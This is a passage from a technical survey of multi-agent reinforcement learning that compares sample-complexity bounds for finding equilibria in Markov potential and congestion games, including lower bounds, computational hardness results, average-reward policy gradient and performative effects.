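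Most of this advantage comes from having players take turns, since the number of episodes Nash-CA needs without a simulator already grows only as $\varepsilon^{-3}$. If we count transitions instead of episodes and treat $H$ as $1/(1-\gamma)$, the leading term of its bound is larger by a factor of $H$, because episodic policies and transition probabilities may differ from step to step. The simulator removes Nash-CA's second term, which grows with $S^2$ and dominates at moderate accuracy. In the example, removing this term and the extra factor of $H$ reduces the bound from 2.4 million transitions to 80,000.

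### Why other equilibria take fewer samples

For some other problems, a simulator brings the exponent down to two. Kaiqing Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that estimating the whole model of a two-player zero-sum game takes about $SA_1A_2/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ transitions. Gen Li, Yuejie Chi and colleagues removed the product of the action counts in 2022. In games with $H$ steps, their algorithm finds a coarse correlated equilibrium for any number of players, or a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, with about

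$$\frac{H^4S\sum_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

transitions. For a fixed number of players, this is optimal up to logarithms. In the same episodic form, the calculation for coordinate ascent gives $H^4S\sum_iA_i\,\Delta_\Phi/\varepsilon^3$, so a potential game costs more by a factor of $\Delta_\Phi/\varepsilon$, the number of rounds.

Li and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step. In every state, the players repeat a one-step game many times, each using a no-regret method, and in each repetition the simulator provides a small number of samples for each player's actions. The estimates from any one repetition are very noisy, and the policies change before anyone can improve those estimates. But the guarantee concerns only the average over all repetitions, where the noise largely cancels. In coordinate ascent, every round needs its own $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples because each accepted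 change has to be a real improvement.

The players in a potential game can't rely on the average in the same way. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the two players' average policies in a one-step zero-sum game, $u$ player 1's payoff and $v$ its average over all repetitions. If neither player has any regret, then

$$\max_x u(x,\bar y)\;\le\;v\;\le\;\min_y u(\bar x,y).$$

Player 1 can get at most $v$ against $\bar y$, and $\bar x$ guarantees Player 1 at least $v$. The average policies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the players need no shared signal.

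If both players receive the same reward, the no-regret conditions instead imply that neither could get more than $v$ by deviating from the average play, but they don't guarantee that $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ together achieve $v$. Suppose the players in the earlier game alternate between (A,A) and (B,B). Their average reward is 0.75, and always choosing A would have given either of them only 0.5, so neither has any regret. But each player's average policy is to choose A half the time. If they do this independently, their expected reward is 0.375, and either could gain 0.125 by switching to A.

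Working backwards is still possible in a potential game. With the policies for later steps fixed, adding future values to the current rewards gives a one-step potential game in every state that the players can reach. But we lack a way to find a Nash equilibrium of such a one-step game from about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples in total, without exponential growth in the number of players. The centralised algorithm for congestion games mentioned earlier does this when the payoffs are sums over resources, but future values can depend on the joint action in ways that cannot be written as such sums.

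## Lower bounds and the gap that remains

Turn-taking finds an equilibrium of a Markov potential game in a number of episodes that grows as $\varepsilon^{-3}$, while the lower bounds grow only as $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Whichever algorithm the players use, some game in the class requires at least as many episodes as the lower bound. A better algorithm or a harder game could close the gap. One-step congestion games already have a better algorithm, because relatively few numbers describe all their payoffs.

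### Two lower bounds

Song and colleagues give two lower bounds. Leaving out constants, one of them is

$$\frac{H^3S\max_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, and it comes from single-player learning. A game in which only one player's actions matter is a Markov potential game, and at an ε-Nash equilibrium that player's policy must be within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. Learning an equilibrium is therefore at least as hard as learning to act alone. Giving every player a separate problem of this kind would not turn the maximum into a sum, because each episode would provide a sample to all the players at once.

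The other bound contains the sum of the action counts:

$$\frac{H^2\sum_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The lower bound applies to algorithms that output a pure equilibrium, and it holds even if all players share the same reward. The proof covers games with at least four players, all with the same even number of actions.

The lower bound uses hard games with one step. Each joint action gives every player a reward of 1 with probability $1/2$, except for a few good joint actions, where the probability is $1/2+\varepsilon$. Song and colleagues choose the good ones so that from any other joint action, some player can reach a good one by changing its own action. That player would gain $\varepsilon$ in expected reward, so only the good joint actions are pure equilibria.

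For example, suppose three players have two actions each, and AAA and BBB are good. In every other joint action, one player differs from the other two and can gain by switching to match them, so two good joint actions out of eight are enough. For seven players with two actions each, the Hamming code, an error-correcting code, provides 16 good joint actions out of 128. In general, the good ones make up at most $4/\sum_iA_i$ of all joint actions.

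Random relabelling of the actions hides which joint actions are good. A learner has to try on the order of $\sum_iA_i$ joint actions to find a good one, and needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ plays to distinguish a probability of $1/2$ from $1/2+\varepsilon$. Multiplying the two gives a lower bound on the order of $\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$.

The proof bounds the information in the samples. If all the rewards were fair coin flips, on average at most $4n/\sum_iA_i$ of $n$ samples would fall on good joint actions, and each of these can provide at most $4\varepsilon^2$ units of information. With $n=\sum_iA_i/(128\varepsilon^2)$, this information can raise the probability of naming a good joint action by at most 1/4. A learner without data succeeds at most half the time, so a learner with these samples fails with probability at least 1/4. Song and colleagues state a constant of 1/32 instead of 1/128.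 Their calculation doesn't support a constant that large, but the error doesn't affect the order of the bound.

In the construction for games with more steps, the first joint action determines whether play moves to a state with reward 1 at every remaining step or to one with reward 0. Changing the transition probability by order $\varepsilon/H$ then changes the total reward by order $\varepsilon$. Detecting this change takes $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which explains the factor $H^2$.

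### What the bounds leave out

This lower bound depends on the restriction to pure equilibria. In the three-player example, if everyone chooses uniformly at random, the other two players both match any action a player picks with probability 1/4, so no player can gain by deviating. The same holds in all the hard games of this proof, because each of a player's actions appears equally often among the good joint actions. Uniformly random play is therefore an exact Nash equilibrium of every hard game, and an algorithm can output it without taking any samples. For algorithms that may output mixed equilibria, such as policy gradient, only the single-player bound with $\max_iA_i$ applies.

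The pure-equilibrium bound also lacks a factor of $S$, the number of states. Placing a copy of the hard game in every state doesn't add this factor, because a different player may be able to improve in each state. The Nash gap measures only one player's gain, and a player who can improve in a tenth of the states gains only about a tenth as much as one who can improve in all of them. Song and colleagues point out that the bound would become $H^2S\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ if the gap were the sum of all players' gains.

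### The size of the gap

None of the upper bounds for Markov potential games discussed so far combines $\varepsilon^{-2}$ with a sum of action counts. Nash-CA's bound has only the sum, and Nash-VI's has only the $\varepsilon^{-2}$. The table adds the lower bounds to the earlier comparison of these two algorithms. All values are for ten players with four actions each, $H=S=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and omit constants and logarithms.

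| Bound | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for pure equilibria | $4\times10^5$ |
| Lower bound from single-player learning | $4\times10^6$ |
| Nash-CA | $8\times10^{10}$ |
| Nash-VI | $10^{14}$ |

Nash-CA's bound is 20,000 times the larger lower bound. The maximum number of rounds, $\Phi_{\max}/\varepsilon$, accounts for a factor of 1,000. The players learn one after another, which contributes another factor of ten, and the second term of Nash-CA's bound doubles the total.

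We cannot tell from the hard games whether those 1,000 rounds are necessary, because the potential in these games has a range of only $\varepsilon$. Nash-CA therefore reaches an equilibrium after a single accepted change and needs only about $\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithms. Proving a lower bound of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ would require games in which the players have to make many small improvements in succession, with fresh data for each. To achieve an upper bound of $\varepsilon^{-2}$, an algorithm would probably have to reuse data across improvements.

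Song and colleagues left the gap as an open problem in 2022. The 2026 papers by Barakat and colleagues and by Etesami don't close it, since their sample bounds have exponents of four or more. Two other 2026 papers study equilibria in general games, not potential games. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6.1 Sol helped find the main proof in one of them, *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*. The other, *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, studies the computing time for two-player games, not the number of samples.

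### Congestion games as a test case

In a one-step congestion game with $F$ roads, a player's action is a set of roads, so each player can have up to $2^F$ actions. Even a bound that depends on the sum of the players' action counts can then be exponential in $F$. *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cui, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) avoids this exponential dependence. It considers both semi-bandit feedback, where players see the reward from each road they use, and bandit feedback, where they see only the total.

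Their centralised algorithm, Nash-UCB, controls all $m$ players. With semi-bandit feedback, each round works as follows:

1. For every road and every possible number of users, the algorithm averages the rewards seen so far and adds a bonus, which shrinks as the data accumulate.
2. These optimistic estimates define a congestion game that the algorithm knows completely. It computes an approximate equilibrium by repeatedly letting the player with the largest gain switch to its best action.
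3. The players play this equilibrium once, and the algorithm records the rewards.

A game with ten players and 20 roads has about $10^{60}$ joint actions, but the algorithm only has to estimate 200 averages. With bandit feedback, it estimates these averages by linear regression on the total rewards.

Nash-UCB needs only $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rounds because its data remain valid when the players change their policies. The expected reward from a road with three users is the same whichever policies the players follow. Step 2 can still take up to $mF/\varepsilon$ improvements, much as in Nash-CA, but the algorithm makes them on its stored estimates, so they take computing time and no new samples.

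Independent learners can't do this, because step 2 requires every player's payoffs. Cui and colleagues' decentralised algorithm uses the same kind of Frank–Wolfe update as Dong and colleagues' method, but players keep their policies fixed for a batch of rounds, and each estimates the average reward of its own roads. Its exploration favours actions that together reveal the most about all the roads, so the noise depends on $F$, not the number of actions.

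The last column of the table is for ten players, 20 roads and $\varepsilon=2$, a tenth of the highest possible total reward.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Order of rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-UCB, centralised | Each road | $mF^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,000 |
| Nash-UCB, centralised | Total only | $m^2F^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 200,000 |
| Frank–Wolfe, decentralised | Each road | $m^{12}F^9/\varepsilon^6$ | $8\times10^{21}$ |
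| Frank–Wolfe, decentralised | Total only | $m^{12}F^{12}/\varepsilon^6$ | $6\times10^{25}$ |

The two results for bandit feedback appeared earlier with lower powers of $F$, because *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* scales the total reward to at most 1 instead of $F$.

Cui and colleagues extend Nash-UCB to Markov congestion games in which each road has its own state. Traffic can affect this state, for instance by making an accident more likely. The number of episodes needed again grows as $\varepsilon^{-2}$. It is polynomial in the number of states per road, even though the number of combined states is exponential in the number of roads. Etesami's result guarantees only an approximate potential for such games.

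Nash-UCB doesn't solve the problem for all potential games, even though every one-step potential game is equivalent to a congestion game, because the equivalent game may need very many roads. A potential for twenty players with two actions each can take 1,048,576 independent values, while $F$ roads have only $20F$ expected rewards. Representing every such potential therefore requires more than 52,000 roads.

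### Faster independent learning in congestion games

Independent learners have since reduced the exponent. *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2023) uses gradient steps on the probability of using each road. The average Nash gap over $T$ rounds falls as $T^{-1/5}$, so reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-5}$ rounds. The paper also addresses computing time. Cui and colleagues' bandit version of Frank–Wolfe needs only polynomially many samples, but in road networks it can take time and memory exponential in the number of roads.

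Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (November 2026) reached $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for a narrower class of games in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*. All players must have the same routes available, and each additional user must strictly increase a road's cost. Players know how many players there are and see how many used each road they took. The expected gap is then guaranteed to be of order $t^{-1/3}$ at every round $t$, including the last.

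The method leads the players to the equilibrium where they all use the same policy. In the earlier example, the two job owners each choose either machine half the time at this equilibrium. If both change their probabilities in the same direction, they collide more often, so the equilibrium is the best policy they can share. But if one moves towards machine A and the other towards machine B, they collide less often. The symmetric equilibrium is therefore a saddle point of the potential, and ordinary gradient steps tend to move away from it.

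Michou and colleagues therefore add a penalty for differing from the average policy. A large enough penalty leaves the symmetric equilibrium as the only optimum and makes the objective strongly convex, which allows fast convergence. Players don't need to exchange policies to compute the penalty, because they can estimate the average from the number of users on a road. But the symmetric equilibrium can be worse for everyone. The job owners each earn 0.7 on average there, but would each earn 1 if they used separate machines.

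### When ε is exponentially small

All the upper bounds above are polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. A bound polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ would be far stronger, since each extra digit of accuracy would add only modest work. The $\varepsilon^{-2}$ lower bounds rule out such a bound when outcomes are random, but they don't apply to one-step games with deterministic rewards, where playing a joint action once reveals its payoffs exactly.

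*Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) provides the missing lower bound for those games. In its model, each player knows only its own payoffs, can compute without limit, and exchanges messages with the others. The paper proves that finding an equilibrium, whether pure or mixed, of a potential game with $m$ players and two actions each can require $2^{\Omega(\sqrt m)}$ bits of communication. The same lower bound applies to the number of payoff queries, and hence to the number of episodes in a deterministic one-step game.

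The proof starts from two players who each choose a point in some region. Both mainly want to be close to each other, but each also slightly prefers points where a certain function is lower. At an equilibrium, they must meet near a local minimum of that function. The function is built so that its local minima encode the end of a long path, so finding an equilibrium reveals the end of the path, as in Babichenko's earlier proof for general games.

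The result extends to approximate equilibria only if $\varepsilon$ is exponentially small in the number of players $m$. Babichenko and Rubinstein note that this is roughly the best possible, because players who take turns switching to a best response reach an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium within order $m/\varepsilon$ switches. For ten players, $m/\varepsilon$ is moderate when $\varepsilon=0.01$ but exceeds $10^{16}$ when $\varepsilon=2^{-50}$.

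### Exact equilibria in a known game

Even if the players know the whole game and need no samples, computing an exact equilibrium can be hard. The class PLS (polynomial local search) contains problems in which a solution must exist because a score cannot keep improving forever. Finding a pure equilibrium of a potential game is such a problem, with the potential as the score, but the sequence of improvements may be exponentially long. CLS (continuous local search) is the corresponding class for continuous problems, such as following a gradient to a stationary point. It consists of the problems in both PLS and PPAD, the class that contains the search for equilibria in general games. A problem in one of these classes is complete for it if a polynomial-time algorithm for that problem would yield one for every problem in the class. Researchers know of no polynomial-time algorithm for any complete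 problem in PLS or CLS.

Finding a pure equilibrium was shown to be PLS-complete for network congestion games in 2004 and for network coordination games in 2011. In a network coordination game, each player has a separate common-interest game with each neighbor and plays the same action in all of them. Finding a mixed equilibrium could have been easier, because a pure equilibrium also counts as a solution to that problem. Babichenko and Rubinstein later showed that the mixed problem is CLS-complete for congestion games in general, but their proof used interactions among five players that don't arise in road networks.

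*The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, September 2026) settled both network cases. Finding any exact Nash equilibrium is CLS-complete in network congestion games, even if the delay on each road is proportional to the number of users, and in network coordination games with only two actions per player.

In their proof, Anagnostides and colleagues start from the problem of finding a stationary point of a quadratic polynomial, which was already known to be CLS-complete. The potential of a coordination game can't contain a square such as $x^2$, because each player's payoff is linear in its own probabilities. They therefore replace $x^2$ with a product $xy$ of two copies of the variable, and add control variables to the potential. If some control variable lies strictly between 0 and 1 at an equilibrium, the corresponding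 copies agree and give a stationary point of the original polynomial. If all the control variables are 0 or 1, they encode the solution of a discrete search problem, and that solution also gives a stationary point.

This is compatible with algorithms that run in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. Converting an approximate solution into an exact one can require an $\varepsilon$ that is exponentially small in the length of the game's description, which makes $1/\varepsilon$ exponentially large.

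If CLS-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, the result rules out methods that take time polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in every potential game. Exact gradients don't help, because they are easy to compute in coordination games, where each payoff is a sum over pairs of players. Under this assumption, no gradient method with polynomial-time updates can guarantee a gap of $\varepsilon$ in all such games within a number of updates polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and the size of the game. Methods that need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ or $\varepsilon^{-1}$ updates remain possible. Some special cases are easier. For example, a pure equilibrium of a network congestion game can be computed in polynomial time if all players travel between the same two points.

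A policy with a very small Nash gap can still be far from every exact equilibrium. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) constructs potential games with two actions per player and a number of players proportional to $n$. If every player must play each action with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the game has an equilibrium at which some player's probabilities differ by at least 1/2 from those at any equilibrium of the original game, even when $\varepsilon$ is as small as $2^{-2^n}$. In the original game, a player could gain only an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$ by deviating from this policy, so its Nash gap is very small.

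## When players maximise long-run average reward

The bounds so far apply to games that end after a fixed number of steps or discount later rewards. But jobs keep arriving at a data center and drivers keep using a road network, so a player there may care only about its average reward per step over a very long time. Policy gradient still finds approximate Nash equilibria of Markov potential games under this criterion, with the same powers of $1/\varepsilon$ as under discounting. The constants differ because they depend on how slowly the influence of past states fades.

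### Average reward and differential values

Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Policy Gradient Methods for Average-Reward Markov Potential Games*, replace each player's value by

$$\rho_i^\pi=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

with rewards between 0 and 1. They assume ergodicity: under every product policy, play can get from any state to any other and doesn't lock into a fixed cycle. The players then spend a definite long-run share of time $\nu^\pi(s)$ in each state, wherever they start. The distancing game from earlier violates this assumption, because under the policies the players learned, play never returns to the distancing state.

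An average-reward Markov potential game has a potential $\Phi(\pi)$ that satisfies the earlier equation with $\rho_i^\pi$ in place of the value. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 is now a hundredth of the highest reward per step, which corresponds to a gap of 1 in discounted value when $\gamma=0.99$.

Since $\rho_i^\pi$ is the same from every starting state, it can't show which states are better to be in. The differential value does this by adding up how far the rewards deviate from their average:

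$$V_i^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(r_i(s_t,a_t)-\rho_i^\pi\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The averaged differential Q-value $\bar Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)$ is the same sum when player $i$ starts with action $a_i$. Player $i$'s gradient has entries $\nu^\pi(s)\,\bar Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)$ and is again one block of the potential's gradient. The players' independent updates together are therefore still gradient ascent on $\Phi$.

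### How a slow game magnifies small changes

Consider a machine that earns 1 per step while it works. A working machine breaks down with probability $q$ per step, and a broken one returns to work with probability $p$. In the long run, the machine works a fraction $p/(p+q)$ of the time. The table shows the effect of raising $p$ by 0.005.

| $p$ and $q$ at first | Share before | Share after | $1/(p+q)$ before |
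|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.524 | 10 |
| 0.005 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 100 |

The last column is also the difference in differential value between a working machine and a broken one. When $p=q=0.005$, a working machine is worth 100 more units of reward than a broken one, because it will probably keep working for a long time. After the change in the last row, the machine is broken a third of the time. In each of those steps, the chance of repair is 0.005 higher than before, so the average reward rises by 1/3 × 0.005 × 100 = 1/6.

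Discounting would cap this effect. With $\gamma=0.9$, the difference in value would be 9.2 instead of 100, and it could not exceed 10 however slow the machine was. Without discounting, an early change matters for as long as it still affects the state.

The curvature grows even faster. The second derivative of the share with respect to $p$ has magnitude $2q/(p+q)^3$, which is 1 in the first row and 10,000 in the last, so a gradient step size that is safe in the first game can badly overshoot in the last.

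Letting $\gamma$ approach 1 in the discounted bounds does not give useful bounds for average reward, even though $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted value approaches the average reward. Kumar, Shufaro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Policy Gradient in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, explain why this fails even for a single player. Multiplied by $1-\gamma$, the standard smoothness constant is $2\gamma A/(1-\gamma)^2$ for $A$ actions, which grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For two actions, it is about 40,000 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 4 million at $\gamma=0.999$, even if the starting state stops affecting the process within a few steps.

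### Two constants in place of the discount factor

Cheng and colleagues measure memory through eigenvalues. The matrix $P^\pi$ of transition probabilities between states has a largest eigenvalue of 1. Let $\lambda_2$ be the second largest in absolute value and define

$$\kappa_0=\max_\pi\frac{1}{1-|\lambda_2(P^\pi)|}.$$

For the machine, $\lambda_2=1-p-q$, so when $p+q$ is at most 1, each policy contributes $1/(p+q)$, shown in the last column of the table. Because $\kappa_0$ is a maximum over policies, one very slow policy makes it large even if the players never use that policy.

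Changing the policy alters the long-run share of time spent in each state. If this effect shrinks by a factor of $|\lambda_2|$ at each step of the chain, its sum over all steps is at most $\kappa_0$ times the initial effect. The potential's second derivative involves two such sums, which gives a factor of $\kappa_0^2$. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the potential is smooth with a constant of order $n\kappa_0^2S^{3/2}A$ for $n$ players, $S$ states and at most $A$ actions per player. They also bound the differential Q-values by $\kappa_0\min(\sqrt{S/\nu_{\min}},\,1/\nu_{\min})$, where $\nu_{\min}$ is the smallest long-run share that any policy gives to any state.

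However, the proof isn't valid for every chain. Disturbances shrink by a factor of $|\lambda_2|$ per step for the machine, and at least that fast in symmetric chains, where a move between two states is as likely in either direction. But if the state records the last two flips of a fair coin, all eigenvalues except the first are zero, so $\kappa_0=1$. By the paper's bound, the state should then stop depending on the starting state after one step. It actually takes two steps, or twenty if the state records twenty flips. In general, the constants must therefore use another measure of memory, such as the mixing time $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$, the number of steps until the distribution of states is close to $\nu^\pi$ from every start. The powers of $\varepsilon$ don't change, because the effect of the starting state fades exponentially fast in every finite game that satisfies the ergodicity assumption.

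The second constant, $\nu_{\min}$, limits the mismatch coefficient $D$, here the largest ratio between the long-run shares of time that play spends in the same state under two policies. $D$ can be as large as $1/\nu_{\min}$. If an owner can raise $p$ from 0.005 to 0.5 while $q$ stays at 0.005, the machine's broken share falls from 50% to 1%, so $D$ is at least 50. With discounting, the players could limit the mismatch by starting in many different states. Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, point out that this doesn't help with average reward, because the long-run shares don't depend on where play starts.

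### Updates with exact gradients

With smoothness established, the argument for discounted games carries over. Cheng and colleagues analyse three methods: projected policy gradient, proximal-Q (the counterpart of the earlier update that follows Q-values directly) and natural gradient. All three need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates, where $\Delta_\Phi$ is the range of the potential, at most $n$:

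| Method | Order of updates |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient | $n\Delta_\Phi D^2S^{5/2}A\kappa_0^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Proximal-Q | $n\Delta_\Phi DS^{3/2}A\kappa_0^2/(\nu_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Natural gradient | $n\Delta_\Phi S^{3/2}A\kappa_0^2/(c\,\nu_{\min}^2\varepsilon^2)$ |

If $D$ is as large as $1/\nu_{\min}$, policy gradient has an extra factor of $S$ compared with proximal-Q, and natural gradient has an extra factor of $1/c$. As before, $c$ is the smallest probability that any player gives to its currently best actions during the run. The theorem for natural gradient also requires the potential's stationary points to be isolated.

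For natural gradient, a different proof replaces $A$ with $S^2\kappa_0/\nu_{\min}^{7/2}$, so the bound no longer depends on the number of actions. However, the new factor is rarely smaller than $A$. With ten states, $\nu_{\min}$ is at most 0.1, so the new factor is smaller only if a player has more than 316,000 actions.

### Estimating the gradient from one long run

Without exact gradients, the players estimate them from a single trajectory, with no resets and no simulator. One update works as follows:

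1. Everyone keeps their policy fixed for $N_1+KN_2$ steps. Each player estimates its average reward from the second half of the first $N_1$ steps.
2. The player divides the remaining steps into $K$ blocks of length $N_2$. In each block, it adds up the differences between its rewards and the estimated average.
3. It divides each sum by the probability of the block's first action and assigns the result to that state and action. The average over all blocks is the gradient estimate.
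4. All players take a projected step, restricted to policies that choose a random action with probability $\alpha$.

The expected squared error is of order $AN_2^2/(\alpha K)$, plus terms that shrink exponentially as $N_1$ and $N_2$ grow. The factor $A/\alpha$ arises because the rarest action may have a probability of only $\alpha/A$.

A block has to be long enough for the effect of its first action to fade. If disturbances shrink by 40% per step, they fall to a thousandth of their original size in 14 steps. If they shrink by 1% per step, as for the slowest machine above, they take 688 steps.

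To reach an ε-Nash equilibrium, the players need $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates with about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ steps each, or $\varepsilon^{-5}$ steps in total, for the same reasons as in discounted games. Cheng and colleagues give the full bounds for policy gradient and proximal-Q as

$$\frac{n^3D^3\Delta_\Phi S^7A^5\kappa_0^9}{\nu_{\min}^{3/2}\varepsilon^5}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n^3D\Delta_\Phi S^{7/2}A^3\kappa_0^5}{\nu_{\min}^{5/2}\varepsilon^5},$$

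up to logarithms. In slowly mixing games, $\kappa_0$ could easily dominate everything else. Making a game ten times slower multiplies the first bound by a billion and the second by 100,000, even if $D$ and $\nu_{\min}$ stay the same.

These exponents are unreliable, though. Both formulas treat the block length as logarithmic, but it also grows in proportion to $\kappa_0$, which adds three powers of $\kappa_0$ to each. However, the proof in the paper's appendix allows much larger gradient errors than the main theorem for policy gradient does. Using the appendix's condition and the full block length gives $\kappa_0^6$ for policy gradient and $\kappa_0^8$ for proximal-Q, so proximal-Q's apparent advantage in slow games may be an artefact of the formulas.

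Cheng and colleagues also found two gaps in the earlier proof by Leonardos and colleagues for sampled policy gradient. That proof wrongly equates one gradient step with the solution of a related optimisation problem, and its guarantee applies to an auxiliary policy that the players cannot compute from samples. The new proof compares each policy with the one that an exact gradient step would produce, and bounds the distance between them by the estimation error.

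### Simulations

The first experiments use exact gradients in randomly generated games with 100 states. The three players share a reward and have four, three and two actions. Cheng and colleagues make half of the states rare by scaling down the probabilities of entering them. In the most extreme version, each of these states is visited about once in 5,000 steps. Rare states slowed all three methods, and policy gradient slowed the most, as the bounds suggest. When the best joint action was only slightly better than the next best, natural gradient sometimes stalled close to an equilibrium.

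These games hardly test slow mixing. Their random transition probabilities spread play across many states at every step, so $|\lambda_2|$ is typically around 0.1 or less and the chain mixes almost immediately.

The experiment with sampled gradients has two players with two actions each and two states. Play enters the first state with probability 0.3 and leaves it with probability 0.1, so it spends 0.3/0.4 = 75% of its time there. Going by the theorem, each update would need about 100 million steps. Cheng and colleagues used 51,000, with step sizes that fell from 0.5 to 0.0001, and the Nash gap still shrank towards zero over seven random seeds. But the players' actions don't affect the transitions in this game, so the long-run share of time spent in each state never changes and the sensitivity problem doesn't arise.

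In a third experiment, two learners control the speed and the turning of a simulated robot. They use a neural-network version of natural gradient, and the robot learns to approach its target faster. This experiment is further from the theory because the state space is continuous and each run ends when the robot crashes, arrives or has taken 500 steps.

### Results since 2024

The $\varepsilon^{-5}$ bound still appears to be the best published one for average-reward Markov potential games. Etesami's literature review from September 2026 lists no later result for them.

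Single-player learning has moved further. Kumar and colleagues proved that policy gradient with exact gradients needs only on the order of $\varepsilon^{-1}$ updates. In October 2026, Arda and Eryilmaz gave a method that uses a simulator and needs about

$$\frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}^2S(A+t_{\mathrm{mix}})\chi^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

transitions, where $\chi$ bounds the mismatch between an optimal policy and the policies used during learning. The guarantee holds for the final policy with high probability. They also prove that estimating the Q-values to accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $t_{\mathrm{mix}}^2S(A+t_{\mathrm{mix}})/\varepsilon^2$ transitions, so methods that rely on such estimates can't avoid the cube of the mixing time.

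Their method increases the step size at every update until the player switches almost completely to its best actions. Several players can't safely do this at once, but they could take turns as in Nash-CA. Each learner then faces an ergodic single-player problem, and the players accept at most $4\Delta_\Phi/\varepsilon$ changes. With $n$ players who have $A_i$ actions each, the total is of order

$$\frac{\Delta_\Phi\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}^2\,S\big(\sum_iA_i+n\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}\big)\chi^3}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

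This short calculation, which is not a published theorem, suggests that with a simulator and coordination, the number of samples needed in average-reward games scales with $\varepsilon$ about as it does in discounted games, and grows only with the cube of the mixing time.

Another line of work relaxes the ergodicity assumption. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) covers single-player problems in which play can enter one of several separate groups of states and never leave. According to Arda and Eryilmaz, the paper's method has sample complexity of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$, and its guarantee is relative only to policies that keep every action's probability above a set minimum.

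Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, instead drops the assumption that the game has a potential. Each player has its own state, which only its own actions affect, and sees only that state and its own rewards. All players update at every step of a single continuing trajectory. The result assumes that, under any policy, the distance between any two distributions over a player's states shrinks by at least a fixed fraction $\theta$ per step. Each player's average regret after $T$ steps then falls as $T^{-1/2}$, with a constant that grows as $1/\theta^2$ and depends on the sizes of the individual players' state spaces, not on their product.

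This rate applies when each player visits every pair of its own states and actions with at least a fixed frequency $\delta$. Its constant grows as $1/\delta^3$, and the loss from this forced exploration is roughly proportional to $\delta$. By these formulas, reducing the total regret to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ steps. Even then, the result is only a coarse correlated equilibrium. For the last policy to approach a Nash equilibrium, the game must satisfy variational stability, meaning that the players' gradients jointly point towards a single equilibrium. The theorem gives no rate for this convergence.

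## When the environment reacts to the policies deployed

In all the games so far, the reward function and the transition probabilities stay fixed while the players learn. In practice, the policies players deploy can change both. Drivers wear out the roads they prefer, and an AI assistant may change the tastes of the people who use it, which rival assistants can then exploit. In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) call these reactions performative effects and extend the convergence theory to them. If the reactions are weak enough, policy gradient still gets close to a kind of equilibrium. But the proven error bounds are useful only for very weak reactions, and natural policy gradient can cycle forever in games where Sahitaj and colleagues conclude that it converges.

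### Two kinds of equilibrium

When the players deploy a joint policy $\sigma$, the environment's rewards become $r_{i,\sigma}$ and its transition probabilities become $P_\sigma$. We write $V_{i,\sigma}^{\pi}$ for player $i$'s value when everyone plays $\pi$ in this environment. In a performative Markov potential game, every $\sigma$ produces a Markov potential game with its own potential $\Phi_\sigma$.

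A deviation can now mean two things. At a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by deploying another policy once the environment has reacted to it:

$$V_{i,\pi}^{\pi}\ge V_{i,(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}.$$

At a performatively stable equilibrium, no player gains by deviating in the environment as it stands:

$$V_{i,\pi}^{\pi}\ge V_{i,\pi}^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}.$$

Suppose a single driver chooses between two roads each day. Road B always gives a reward of 0.5. Road A gives $1-0.8p$, where $p$ is the probability with which the driver has been using it, because use wears it down. The stable policy is $p=0.625$, where both roads give 0.5 and the driver has no reason to change. A driver who anticipated the wear would choose $p=0.3125$ and get an average reward of 0.578. Ordinary learning leads to the stable policy, since the data come from the environment as it currently is and don't show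 how it would respond to a different policy.

A stable equilibrium need not exist if the environment reacts abruptly. If road A pays 1 when $p$ is below 1/2 and nothing otherwise, the driver always wants to switch. Sahitaj and colleagues therefore limit how fast the environment can change. For any two joint policies,

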